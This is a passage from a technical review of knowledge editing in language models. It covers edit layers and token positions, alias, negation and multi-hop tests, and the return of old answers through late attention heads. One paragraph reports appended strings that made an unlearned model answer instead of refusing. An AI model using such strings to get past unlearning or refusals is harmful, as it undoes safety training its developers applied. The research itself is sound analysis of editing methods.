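| ROME, end of question | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, subject | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT, end of question | 37.6 | 27.1 |

The formula for other keys helps explain the especially large loss on paraphrases with ROME. The key at the end of a question depends on the wording of the whole question, so a paraphrase can produce a very different key, whereas the key at the subject is unaffected by the words after the name. In early layers, the vector at the end of the question may also contain little information about the subject, because that information reaches the final position in later layers.

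The subject's last token is the right place for ROME's small update to one MLP, but a less restricted method can work elsewhere. Deng and colleagues' own method, UnKE, edits at the end of the question and, by their account, outperforms strong existing methods even on simple facts. It optimizes an entire layer, including its attention, and constrains the vectors at the earlier tokens to stay the same.

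The diffusion models provide another check because their attention runs in both directions, so every token in a name can draw on the whole name. If the last subject token were a good target only because it is the first to see the complete name, it should lose its advantage in these models. Park and Jo found that MEMIT still worked best at the last subject token. Edits at the first subject token were also strong, but success dropped sharply for edits after the name. Dream may have inherited this pattern from Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model whose weights it started from, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. Access to the whole name may explain why the first token works well in these models, but it cannot explain why the last one works better.

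### Shallow and deep edits

ROME's high scores at almost every layer concern the edited prompt. Differences between layers become clearer when researchers also examine rewordings and side effects.

*LSTMem* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory systems for language models, compared edits at three depths in Qwen3.5-2B. The edits used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each edit could change eight consecutive layers, with the same number of trainable parameters at every depth. The results, in percent, cover 19,086 zsRE edits, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

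| Layers edited | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 94.4 | 63.1 |
| 9–16 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 92.7 | 69.3 |
| 17–24 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 | 67.3 |

The deepest edits were the easiest to recall but did by far the most damage to unrelated facts, even though training was meant to protect those facts. The middle layers offered the best compromise, much as they did for ROME in GPT-2 XL. But these edits changed the attention part of each layer, not the MLPs, so the similar result can't confirm that middle MLPs store facts. It suggests that depth matters for reasons not specific to the MLP. The researchers also made up to 512 edits in a row before resetting the model, so some of the damage may have built up over successive edits.

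Editing several adjacent layers can also help. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), edits to Llama-3-8B did worst at ROME's preset layer, better at a layer chosen by an algorithm, and best when they also covered the neighboring layers. The paper takes this as evidence that knowledge is distributed across layers. But the extra layers may help simply because they give the edit more weights to change, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations.

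In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a side effect in models that also process images, and it depends strongly on the depth of the edit. They edited models to give a new name for the person in a picture, such as "Donald Trump" for a picture of Joe Biden. When they then asked for Biden's full name without a picture, many edited models answered "Trump", which would not happen if the edit had changed only how the model recognizes the picture.

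In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the rate of this confusion was 26.1 percent before editing. Fine-tuning shallow layers raised it to 45.1 percent, and fine-tuning deep layers raised it to 99.1 percent. With MEND, which uses a trained auxiliary network to produce the weight changes, the rate was 59.7 percent for shallow layers and 97.2 percent for deep ones. Nearly all of these edits succeeded on the original picture question, so the usual test of success would not have revealed the difference between shallow and deep edits.

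When Wu and colleagues varied the depth of fine-tuning in smaller steps, confusion rose slowly over the first layers and steeply from the middle ones. They suggest that the steep rise begins where the model finishes combining the pieces of the image into an entity. Edits to earlier layers would then affect which entity the model recognizes, and edits to later layers would affect what it knows about that entity.

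Of these depth comparisons, this one comes closest to supporting the assembly explanation, but the evidence is incomplete. After shallow MEND edits, LLaVA still used facts about the original person in 92.6 percent of its answers to questions such as where the pictured person went to university, almost exactly as often as before editing. The shallow edits caused less confusion in text, but they had not made the model treat the pictured person as someone else. The curve is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that deeper edits act closer to the output and so more easily attach the new name to the old one. The models were also assembling an entity from pieces of an image, and joining the tokens of a written name may work differently.

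### A necessary step or an override

ROME can succeed at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. One explanation is that, as Hochman and colleagues suggest, an edit may work by changing a step that recall requires, wherever the fact is stored. This would explain why the position of the edit matters so much, if most information about the Space Needle passes through the vector at "le".

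Hase and colleagues propose instead that an edit in one layer overrides what the other layers contribute. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also point out that rearranging a model's layers usually damages it badly, so one layer should not be able to replace another so easily. But ROME optimizes v* with the rest of the network running, so it can make the new value strong enough to outweigh whatever the other layers add in favor of the old answer.

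Late layers help separate the two explanations. By then, the model has usually copied the fact to the final position, so the answer should no longer depend on the subject's vector. *Relation Before Entity* found that replacing this vector in late layers with another entity's natural vector rarely changed the answer. But ROME's average rewrite score in GPT-J was still above 96 percent at layer 25 of 28. The experiments used different models and measures, so their results are not directly comparable, but the large contrast suggests that an optimized vector can make late attention transfer an answer it would not normally transfer. This favors the override explanation in those layers. In early and middle layers, an edit can both change a necessary step and override other contributions, so its success does not show which mattered.

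Results from the diffusion models also suggest that edits can work even when recall is spread out. Restoring a clean state at the last subject token helped these models less than it helped comparable left-to-right models, even for facts on which both were equally confident. Park and Jo infer that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. Edits with a one-token answer still worked about as well in both kinds of model.

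Edits in the diffusion models became much less reliable only when the new answer had several tokens. The cause was MEMIT's objective for computing the new value, which masked the whole answer, although during generation the model also processes partly completed answers. Including those in the optimization restored much of the lost performance. The failure involved the tokens of the answer, not those of the subject's name.

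An override would leave the old fact in the layers the edit did not touch, including any alternative computation paths like those Hochman and colleagues found. The new value can outweigh the old fact when the key matches, but if another name or token split produces only 30 percent of the change, the model may give the old answer again.

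## Testing edits with other names, wordings and token splits

Researchers can edit one fact and then ask about it in different ways to test how much the edit depends on its key, without looking inside the model. Questions that use another name, describe the entity without naming it, or split the name into different tokens can change the key at the edited layer. If the edit fails just as badly on questions that keep the name and change only the words around it, a changed key is probably not the main cause.

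### Six tests around one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits, which tests the facts surrounding an edited one. They took the facts from Wikidata, a public database. Of these, 2,000 were recent additions, 1,000 were random and 1,000 concerned popular entities. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and shows the six criteria:

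- Logical generalization: Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: the model should combine the edit with facts about the new object, such as the profession of Prince's sibling.
- Compositionality II: the edit should hold when the question reaches Prince through something else, as in "the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records".
- Subject aliasing: Prince Roger Nelson should have the new sibling too.
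- Preservation: Tyka Nelson, his real sister, should still be his sibling.
- Relation specificity: his mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME on four models, from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and MEMIT and MEND on some of them. Average accuracy over the criteria was only 38 to 66 percent. Hard questions don't fully explain these scores, because LLaMA averaged 29 points higher than with ROME when the researchers left its weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

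Subject aliasing was the exception, with at least 86.8 percent accuracy in every setting. But the test was easier because the researchers scored only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. For example, they dropped a question about Prince Roger Nelson's siblings if the model did not already know who they were. The high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that an edit is tied to one name.

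The Prince example is also a weak test because an edit tied entirely to the word "Prince" could pass it. ROME stores the new sibling under the key at "Prince". The full name ends in "Nelson", so its last subject token has a different key and may receive only part of the change. But the full name also starts with "Prince", and if both questions open with "The siblings of", the attention mask makes the vector at "Prince" identical in the two. The edited layer therefore makes the same change there, and attention can carry it to "Nelson" or directly to the end of the question. Editing "Prince Roger Nelson" and then asking about "Prince" would be a harder test, because the edited key at "Nelson" would be missing.

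### Newer alias scores

Later studies of the popular subset report very different alias scores. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used 120 edits in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, and they don't mention filtering for questions that the model could answer before the edit in their description of the test. Park and Jo used 100 edits and, like Cohen and colleagues, counted only the edits that worked. The table gives the scores as percentages.

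| Study | Editor and model | Edits that worked | Correct on aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | All settings | Only these counted | 86.8 or more |
| Cao and colleagues | ROME, GPT-2 XL | 96 | 53 |
| Cao and colleagues | MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 55 | 22 |
| Cao and colleagues | ROME, Llama-2-7B | 99 | 73 |
| Cao and colleagues | MEMIT, Llama-2-7B | 98 | 79 |
| Park and Jo | MEMIT, Llama-3 | 44, only these counted | 100 |
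| Park and Jo | MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 99, only these counted | 100 |

MEMIT's low score on GPT-2 XL is partly due to edits that failed. Failed edits explain ROME's score on the same model less well, since 96 percent of its edits worked but the model gave the new answer to only 53 percent of alias questions.

Even this gap may have little to do with keys. Cao and colleagues also tested a method that gives the model the new fact and 16 worked examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. It scored 96 percent on the edited question and 1 percent on aliases in GPT-2 XL, and 93 and 5 percent in Llama-2-7B. A mismatch with an edited key cannot explain the low alias scores, because no layer was edited. The models may not have connected the two names, which would also explain some of ROME's failures. Alternatively, the examples may have taught the models to apply the new fact only to the exact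 name.

*SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of that name, reports that MEMIT scored 13.1 percent on aliases, while SUIT and AlphaEdit both scored 100 percent. AlphaEdit limits its weight changes to directions that leave the layer's output the same for a sample of existing keys. MEMIT also scored 7.4 percent on preservation in this test, compared with 100 percent for the other two. Its edits had apparently damaged the model's knowledge more widely, so its low alias score is weak evidence of a problem specific to aliases.

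Edits usually carry over to an alias when the edit worked and the model already knew the alias. Aliases therefore seem to fail less often than the key formula alone would suggest, although overlapping names, like Prince's, probably inflate the scores.

### Questions without the name

Edits can also be tested with prompts that describe the entity instead of naming it. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports informal tests of ROME on GPT-2 and GPT-J. After an edit changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French, the model answered "French" whenever the prompt contained his name, but "Spanish" when the prompt called him the founder of Amazon. After an edit to the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered "French" when the prompt described her as the lead actress in one of her films. An edit about where cheese comes from had no effect on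 "fromage", though it sometimes changed the answers for cheddar and feta.

These results come from single prompts and, according to the post, vary with the wording, but they fit an edit that takes effect only when a similar key appears. In another test, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still named it as the famous tower in Paris, then added that it was in Rome. The edit seems to have had no effect until the model had written the tower's name.

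RippleEdits tests descriptions on a larger scale through Compositionality II, which edits almost never pass in the recent studies. Cao and colleagues report 0 percent for ROME on GPT-2 XL and 4 percent on Llama-2-7B, and Park and Jo report 0 percent for MEMIT on both of their models. On Compositionality I, which keeps the name in the question, ROME scores 22 and 20 percent and MEMIT scores 45 and 39 percent. Removing the name therefore lowers the scores, but most edits fail even with the name present, because a chained question also requires the model to retrieve a second fact.

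The older results show no such gap. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME scored about 38 percent on both criteria in GPT-2 XL. The studies used different filters and small samples, so the near-total failure in the newer results may depend partly on which questions the studies included.

If an edit fails because another route still leads to the old knowledge, the model should give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found the old answer in 27 percent of them in GPT-2 XL, 24 percent in GPT-NeoX and 20.5 percent in LLaMA. In the rest, the model gave another wrong answer or unrelated text, or avoided answering with phrases such as "a mystery". Most of these failures were therefore not cases of old knowledge simply returning. They don't rule out a mismatched key, though, because a partial change might also produce a third answer, like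 "Spanish" for Bezos.

### Other token splits

Alternative token splits are a cleaner test than aliases and descriptions, which may fail only because the model has learned one expression less well than another. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that, across five models, six datasets and six techniques, an average of 38.6 percent of a prompt's alternative token splits still returned the old answer after an edit or unlearning.

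This is the strongest behavioral evidence for the token part of the assembly explanation. The model gave the old answer, which shows that it still recognized what the question was about. The result also fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that unusual splits can lead to different vectors for the same word. However, splitting a prompt differently can also change tokens outside the name, so the average does not show how many of these failures come from the name itself.

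### Several edits to one subject

Edits can also fail when the name and its tokens stay the same. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, studied this in models edited to change several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. These edits share a key because they share a name, but a matrix can return only one value for each key. The existing method MEMIT-Merge therefore searches for one value that produces all the new answers.

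In Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on 99.2 percent of edits when the prompt was a statement to complete, as it had been during editing. When the prompt was instead an instruction to answer a question about the same fact, accuracy fell to 75.5 percent.

Liu, Si and colleagues found that the subject's keys were similar across statements, questions and instructions, so a very different key was not the reason. The average cosine similarities were 0.88 to 0.92, and above 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B. Keys for different subjects had similarities of only 0.04 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama.

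The researchers proposed that the edited value had become too fragile to withstand even small differences between keys. They tested this by adding random noise to the value and measuring the tolerance radius, R, which is the largest amount of noise at which the model still gave the new answer in more than 90 percent of trials. In Qwen, R averaged 92.9 for a single edit but only 23.3 when one value had to work for several facts. The training gradients for the different facts were almost at right angles, so few values could work for all of them at once.

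They then calculated how far a new wording moves the output that the edit adds:

D = ‖ΔW (k′ − k)‖

Here ΔW is the change to the weights, k is the key from the original statement, and k′ is the key from the question or instruction. D averaged 26.1, slightly more than the tolerance of 23.3. The proposed explanation is that the update formula uses the inverse of the key covariance C, which can magnify small differences in directions where keys rarely vary. Replacing C with the identity matrix lowered D to 17.4.

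Their remedy, RoSE, makes this replacement and also optimizes the value over eight phrasings of each fact. The table compares the accuracy of RoSE and MEMIT-Merge on instructions, in percent.

| Model and method | Edited fact | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
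| Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

RoSE helps without much extra damage to unrelated facts, but about a third of the paraphrased questions still fail. Comparing D with R also explains less than the paper suggests. If edits always failed when D exceeded R, MEMIT-Merge would have failed much more often than it did. R measures tolerance to random noise, whereas a change of wording shifts the output in a particular direction, which could matter more or less than noise of the same size. In Llama, the identity matrix lowered D only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7, so RoSE's gains there probably depend heavily on the additional phrasings.

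The failure is clear. It happens because one value has to serve several facts and the update is sensitive to small changes in the key. Joining tokens has little to do with it, since the model receives the same name and forms nearly the same key.

Keys for different names can also be too similar. Liu, Si and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5 between the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". With both MEMIT-Merge and RoSE, editing a model to output that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 also made it output that he released the iPhone 11.

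Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found a similar pattern with five editors on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed, but also 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed the same. Unwanted changes were more common when the neighboring fact's key was closer to the edited key. Wanted changes were most common at moderate closeness and could become rarer at high closeness, when the neighboring facts needed different new answers. These are correlations, but the unwanted changes fit the update formula, in which similar keys usually receive more of the edit.

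### The case for shortcuts

Liu, Si and colleagues also suggest that single edits survive rewording so well because a single edit makes the model likely to give the new answer whenever the name appears. High paraphrase scores would then reflect overfitting to the name rather than a well-integrated fact.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, centers on the same suspicion. It compares editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon, even though the picture looks no more like a gibbon than before. An edit might likewise make a model output "English" after Danielle Darrieux's name without changing what it treats as true.

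In their simplest test, the edited model judges whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. The name is unchanged and the statement already contains the new answer, so the model only has to agree. In a second test, they end the prompt with "is not" and count how often the model still gives the new answer, which it should now avoid. They tested nine editing methods on four datasets. The table shows the results for MEMIT, in percent.

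| Model and dataset | Gives new answer | Calls it true | Gives it after "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 93.4 | 37.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 96.5 | 48.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 14.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 95.4 | 64.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 6.2 |
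| Llama-3-8B, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 60.0 |

On CounterFact, the edited Qwen model gives the new answer 93.4 percent of the time but accepts it as true only 37.3 percent. A changed key probably doesn't explain this gap, because Liu, Si and colleagues found similar keys for statements and instructions in the same model.

The researchers also reversed the negation test: they used "is not English" for the edit, then asked the ordinary question. On CounterFact, Qwen still produced the edited word in 74.4 percent of cases and Llama in 81.5 percent. MEMIT adds the same vector at the end of the name whether or not a negation follows, and a vector that promotes "English" in one sentence tends to promote it in the other.

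*But is it really in Rome* reports a more extreme example from another project. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome", so just mentioning the Louvre affected what the model said about someone else.

The negation results are weaker than the true-or-false results. Liu, Xu and colleagues do not report how the unedited models complete the same sentences. A model that stores French as Darrieux's mother tongue could correctly continue "is not" with "English", so some of these answers may reflect the old fact. The researchers also say every method collapses on every dataset, but on Wiki-CounterFact the edited Llama model continued "is not" with the new answer only 6.2 percent of the time.

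The true-or-false test also has limits. The researchers made 2,000 edits before testing, so some of the drop may reflect accumulated damage. Accuracy also doesn't drop for every method on every dataset. With AlphaEdit, Llama scored 65.4 percent on the ordinary Wiki-CounterFact questions and 65.8 percent on the true-or-false version. Still, the drops on CounterFact and MQuAKE are large for almost every method, and they are the best evidence that an edit can change the text a model produces about a name without changing which statements about that name it labels true.

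Cao and colleagues found that edits can also fail when the name is unchanged. ROME succeeded on all the edited CounterFact prompts in GPT-2 XL. When the prompt included the new answer followed by an insistence that it was wrong, only 36 percent of the edits held. When the prompt also included a statement of the old fact, only 7 percent held. These tests are harsher than a true-or-false question because the first prompt pushes the model toward a different answer and the second supplies it.

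### Failures that a changed key can explain

If edits fail because the subject key changes, they should fail when the name is missing, different or split into other tokens. Words after the name, such as "is not", leave the key unchanged, so a changed key does not explain the failures they cause. Words before the name can shift the key, but they shifted it only slightly in the same-subject experiments. The token-split result therefore supports the assembly explanation, and alias failures may support it where the model already knew both names. The true-or-false and negation failures do not support the explanation's claims about tokens.

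However, they don't refute its claims about layers. A true-or-false question may depend on parts of the model that the edit did not change, and the old fact could survive there even if the name is a single token. We can't distinguish this possibility from the shortcut account by behavior alone, because under either one a model could say "English" in one sentence and reject it in the next.

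## What happens inside edited models when old answers return or chains of facts break

When edited models fail, researchers trace the computation inside them to learn whether the failure comes from old knowledge that survived the edit or from a shortcut the model learned. They have mostly studied prompts that make the old answer return and questions that combine an edited fact with another fact.

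### Prompts that bring back the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when certain text comes first. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but with Biden if the prompt starts with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They tried three prefixes: a question of this kind, a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times.

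The table shows how often (in percent) Llama-3-8B gave the old answer after edits to CounterFact facts. Each of these edits had made the new answer more probable than the old one on the plain prompt.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

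Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already brought back the old answer in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these numbers are not general failure rates. Every prefix also mentions the old answer, so the model might copy it from the prompt. Prefixes that repeat an unrelated name would show how much of the effect is copying.

The researchers ran each edited model with and without the prefix, then copied single vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it to find where the old answer becomes more likely relative to the new one. Vectors from early layers at the last subject token made the new answer less likely. Vectors from later layers at the final position made the old answer more likely than the new one, which the paper calls a "reversal of the residual stream".

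Converting the vectors at the name into vocabulary scores gave a similar result. The prefix weakened the new answer in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the old answer, "Biden," still ranked below it. This counts against the version of the assembly explanation in which unedited layers rebuild the old fact at the name, since "Biden" should then have risen there. But the conversion is unreliable in early layers, so it could miss a fact stored in another form.

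### The late heads that carry the old answer

At the final position, MLPs tended to lower the probability of the old answer, while a few late attention layers raised it. When Xie and colleagues set the output of these attention layers to zero, the reversal disappeared.

They then looked for the individual heads responsible, choosing those whose own output gave the old answer a probability above 10 percent. Switching these heads off in Llama models edited with ROME lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. On average, the old answer remained more probable than the new one in all six combinations of model and editing method, so these heads account for only part of the failure.

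A further step divided each head's output into simpler parts. A head multiplies its input by an output matrix, and singular value decomposition rewrites the result as a sum:

z = Σ λᵢ uᵢ

The directions uᵢ (the left singular vectors) depend only on the head's weights, while the amounts λᵢ also depend on the prompt. For each head, the researchers picked the 5 or 10 percent of directions that most supported the old answer. In one head in layer 31, the top 10 percent alone put the old answer among the five highest-scoring tokens in 73.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent for the new answer. Some of that gap is inevitable because the researchers picked directions that favored the old answer. Removing those directions is a better test. It lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4 to 48.6 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.1 to 22.7 percent.

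ROME and MEMIT edit MLPs in layers far below these heads and leave the heads' weights unchanged. The result is therefore consistent with part of an old fact surviving in late attention. Geva and colleagues' finding that attention weights link names to answers also suggests this. But a head that copied "Biden" from the prefix would behave the same way. The experiments locate the failure in late extraction without showing whether the heads draw on stored knowledge or on the prompt.

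The extension to unlearning avoids some of this ambiguity. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget 50 targets, one at a time, with gradient ascent, which makes the original answers less likely. They then searched for strings that made the model answer instead of refusing when added to the end of a question, and these strings did not have to contain the answer. Late heads were again active, and removing the top 10 percent of their directions lowered the old answer's probability from 54.0 to 29.0 percent. However, only 50 prompts about 26 targets met the criteria for this test, and the researchers had again chosen the directions because they supported the old answer.

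### Attention drawn to the edited name

Edits can also make the new answer too strong. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited facts in GPT-J, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location to New York. They then asked the model about another property of the tower, such as its color, or put the edited fact before a question about the Louvre.

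ROME did little damage on the usual test of neighboring subjects. The model preferred the true answer in 79.5 percent of cases after editing, compared with 82.4 percent before. On other properties of the edited subject, the rate fell from 79.7 to 11.9 percent. When the edited fact was placed before prompts about neighboring subjects, the rate fell from 62.0 to 30.4 percent.

To find the source, Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model with some of its layer outputs replaced by those of the edited model. In the test that put the edited fact first, the edit had lowered the correct answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Replacing the outputs of six MLP layers near the edit reproduced up to 4.59 points of this drop, as expected. Replacing the outputs of six attention layers in the middle and upper part of the network reproduced up to 3.74 points, although the edit had not changed any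 attention weights.

The final position attended too strongly to the last token of the edited name, a change the paper calls attention drift. The increase in attention in each layer's most affected head correlated with the probability of the wrong answer at 0.55 in the Louvre test and 0.53 in the color test. Drift toward other tokens correlated almost as strongly in the Louvre test (0.49), so the correlations alone don't show that the problem is specific to the name. Intervening on attention gave better evidence. Restoring the original attention pattern in ten consecutive layers cut the wrong answer's probability by 54.0 percent in one test and 89.6 percent in the other.

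Attention drift fits the idea that an edit works by overriding other contributions. ROME's objective does not stop the new value from drawing attention in unrelated questions. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for drift in the most affected heads, scores on the two tests improved by up to 130.9 and 295.8 percent, while edit success fell by only 0.19 percent. This failure comes from the training objective and its effect on extraction. The name's tokens stay the same, and the failure can occur even if no old fact survives in the model.

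### Which components support a successful edit

Cao and colleagues measured how much each component supports the old and new answers after an edit. For a component with output c, added to a residual stream h at the final position, the contribution to an answer y is

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They subtracted the same quantity in the unedited model and averaged the differences over about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers gave the new answer most of its extra support. Attention and MLPs in the middle layers both reduced support for the old answer. The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that only adds examples to the prompt.

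Most of the direct support for ROME's new answer comes from attention, whose weights ROME doesn't change. This fits the usual account of attribute extraction. But the calculation attributes the answer to the attention that copies it, not to the edited MLP that supplies the information, so it can't show where the new fact is stored.

A test that changed activations instead of weights supported the role of late attention. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Cao and colleagues steered attention outputs at the final position toward those from prompts with the new answer. Steering layers 20 to 36 succeeded for 85.8 percent of edits, compared with 0.8 percent for layers 0 to 16 and 22.5 percent for layers 31 to 47. Steering MLP outputs in layers 15 to 40 succeeded for 3.3 percent.

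The full method, which also steers the residual stream just after attention, does better than weight edits when the question describes the edited entity instead of naming it. On these questions from RippleEdits, it scored 45 percent in GPT-2 XL and 25 percent in Llama-2-7B, whereas ROME almost always failed. The method may do better because it intervenes at the final position, so it doesn't need a matching key at the name. However, the researchers also fitted the method, but not ROME, on prompts about the logical implications of each edit.

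### A chained question, layer by layer

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that ROME has edited to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", the model first has to infer that the tallest building is the Burj Khalifa (the "bridge entity") and then recall its country.

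If the edit is in layer 5, its key is the vector that normally appears there at the end of "Burj Khalifa". The question contains "the tallest building in the world" instead of that name, and the early layers gradually turn this phrase into a representation of the Burj Khalifa. If this takes until layer 9, the vector at layer 5 doesn't yet resemble the edited key, so the edited MLP adds little or none of the new fact. Only higher layers can then use the representation, and if those layers can recall the building's country, they still recall the United Arab Emirates.

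In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied the timing problem in six unedited models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since these might not require two steps. They then used the *Patchscopes* method to find the first layer from which the model could write out each entity.

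In Llama-2-7B, the bridge entity (such as "John Lennon") became readable at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer ("Yoko Ono") became readable at the final position at layer 16.2. The averages include only questions the model answered correctly and entities the method could read, which were 56 percent of bridge entities and 73 percent of answers. Cao and colleagues applied ROME at layer 5 of this model and MEMIT at layers 4 to 8, which is mostly too early for a bridge entity that forms around layer 9. However, Hochman and colleagues' results suggest that the model might be able to use an entity before the method can read it.

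If models fail because the bridge entity appears too late, it should appear at a later layer for questions they get wrong than for those they get right. In Llama-3-8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 for wrong answers and layer 8.9 for right ones. The differences were smaller in the other five models, and in two of them the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

The more direct evidence comes from back-patching, an experiment in which Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier one, so that the model processed it again with layers it had already passed through. This corrected 32 to 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. They counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these figures reflect the best choice of layers for each question and probably include some answers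 corrected by chance.

Later studies also find important components above the layers that editing methods usually change. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) scored the components of GPT-2 Large on 100 chained questions and found one group of important MLPs in layers 0 to 10 and another around layers 17 to 22. *ACE* (2025) argues that editing methods fail on chained questions because they overlook deeper MLP layers that hold facts, as well as the layers that activate them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead proposes that even when a model stores every fact in a chain, its shallow layers may recall the later entities too weakly, and attention in deeper layers may extract too little. This gives the final extraction step a larger role than an explanation based on timing alone.

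### Writing one fact into several layers

He et al. tested the timing explanation on edited models. If an edit fails because its layer comes too early or too late, copies of it in several layers should help. They ran ROME separately at different layers of GPT-J, then combined the edited layers in one model. They used questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of chained questions. The edited fact was the first step in 240 questions and the second in 359, as in the Burj Khalifa example. The last column of the table shows how often the model still preferred the original answer for neighboring subjects in CounterFact. All figures in the table are percentages.

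| Edited layers | Edited fact first | Edited fact second | Average | Neighboring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

The single-layer results fit the timing explanation. Early edits work better when the edited fact comes first in the chain, and late edits work better when it comes second. With the second fact edited at layer 5, the model correctly answered 79.7 percent of direct questions about it but only 3.9 percent of chained questions. With the edit at layer 20, it correctly answered 28.1 percent of direct questions and 10.0 percent of chained ones. The advantage of late edits is larger than the chained scores alone suggest, because late edits succeed less often even on direct questions.

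Late edits probably do poorly on direct questions for a separate reason. He et al. compared the subject's key in the original prompt with its key in a rewording, and their cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. The subject's vector evidently picks up more of the surrounding text at each stage of the network, so a late-layer key taken from one prompt fits other prompts less well.

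Six copies nearly doubled average accuracy, from 16.1 to 31.6 percent, but the share of neighboring facts that remained intact fell from 76.3 to 17.0 percent, and the model's text became much more repetitive. The whole gain came from questions in which the edited fact was second. When it was first, six copies did slightly worse than a single edit at layer 5.

This difference weakens the evidence for timing. When the edited fact comes second, the correct answer is the new object, such as Spain. A model that now outputs "Spain" for many other buildings would get some of these questions right without completing the chain. When the edited fact comes first, the correct answer is a different word, so overproducing the new object can only lower accuracy.

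He and colleagues found that editing the first step of a chain makes the model more likely to answer with the bridge entity instead of the correct final answer. They looked at cases in which the model would have answered correctly if they had excluded the bridge entity as an answer. The bridge entity displaced the correct answer in 3.2 percent of these cases before editing, 29.8 percent after one edit at layer 5, and 55.8 percent after six copies of the edit. The original answer also remained among the ten most likely tokens for 46 percent of the edited facts. ROME therefore seems to add a stronger signal without removing the old one, and more copies strengthen the new signal.

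### New facts that a model can state but not use

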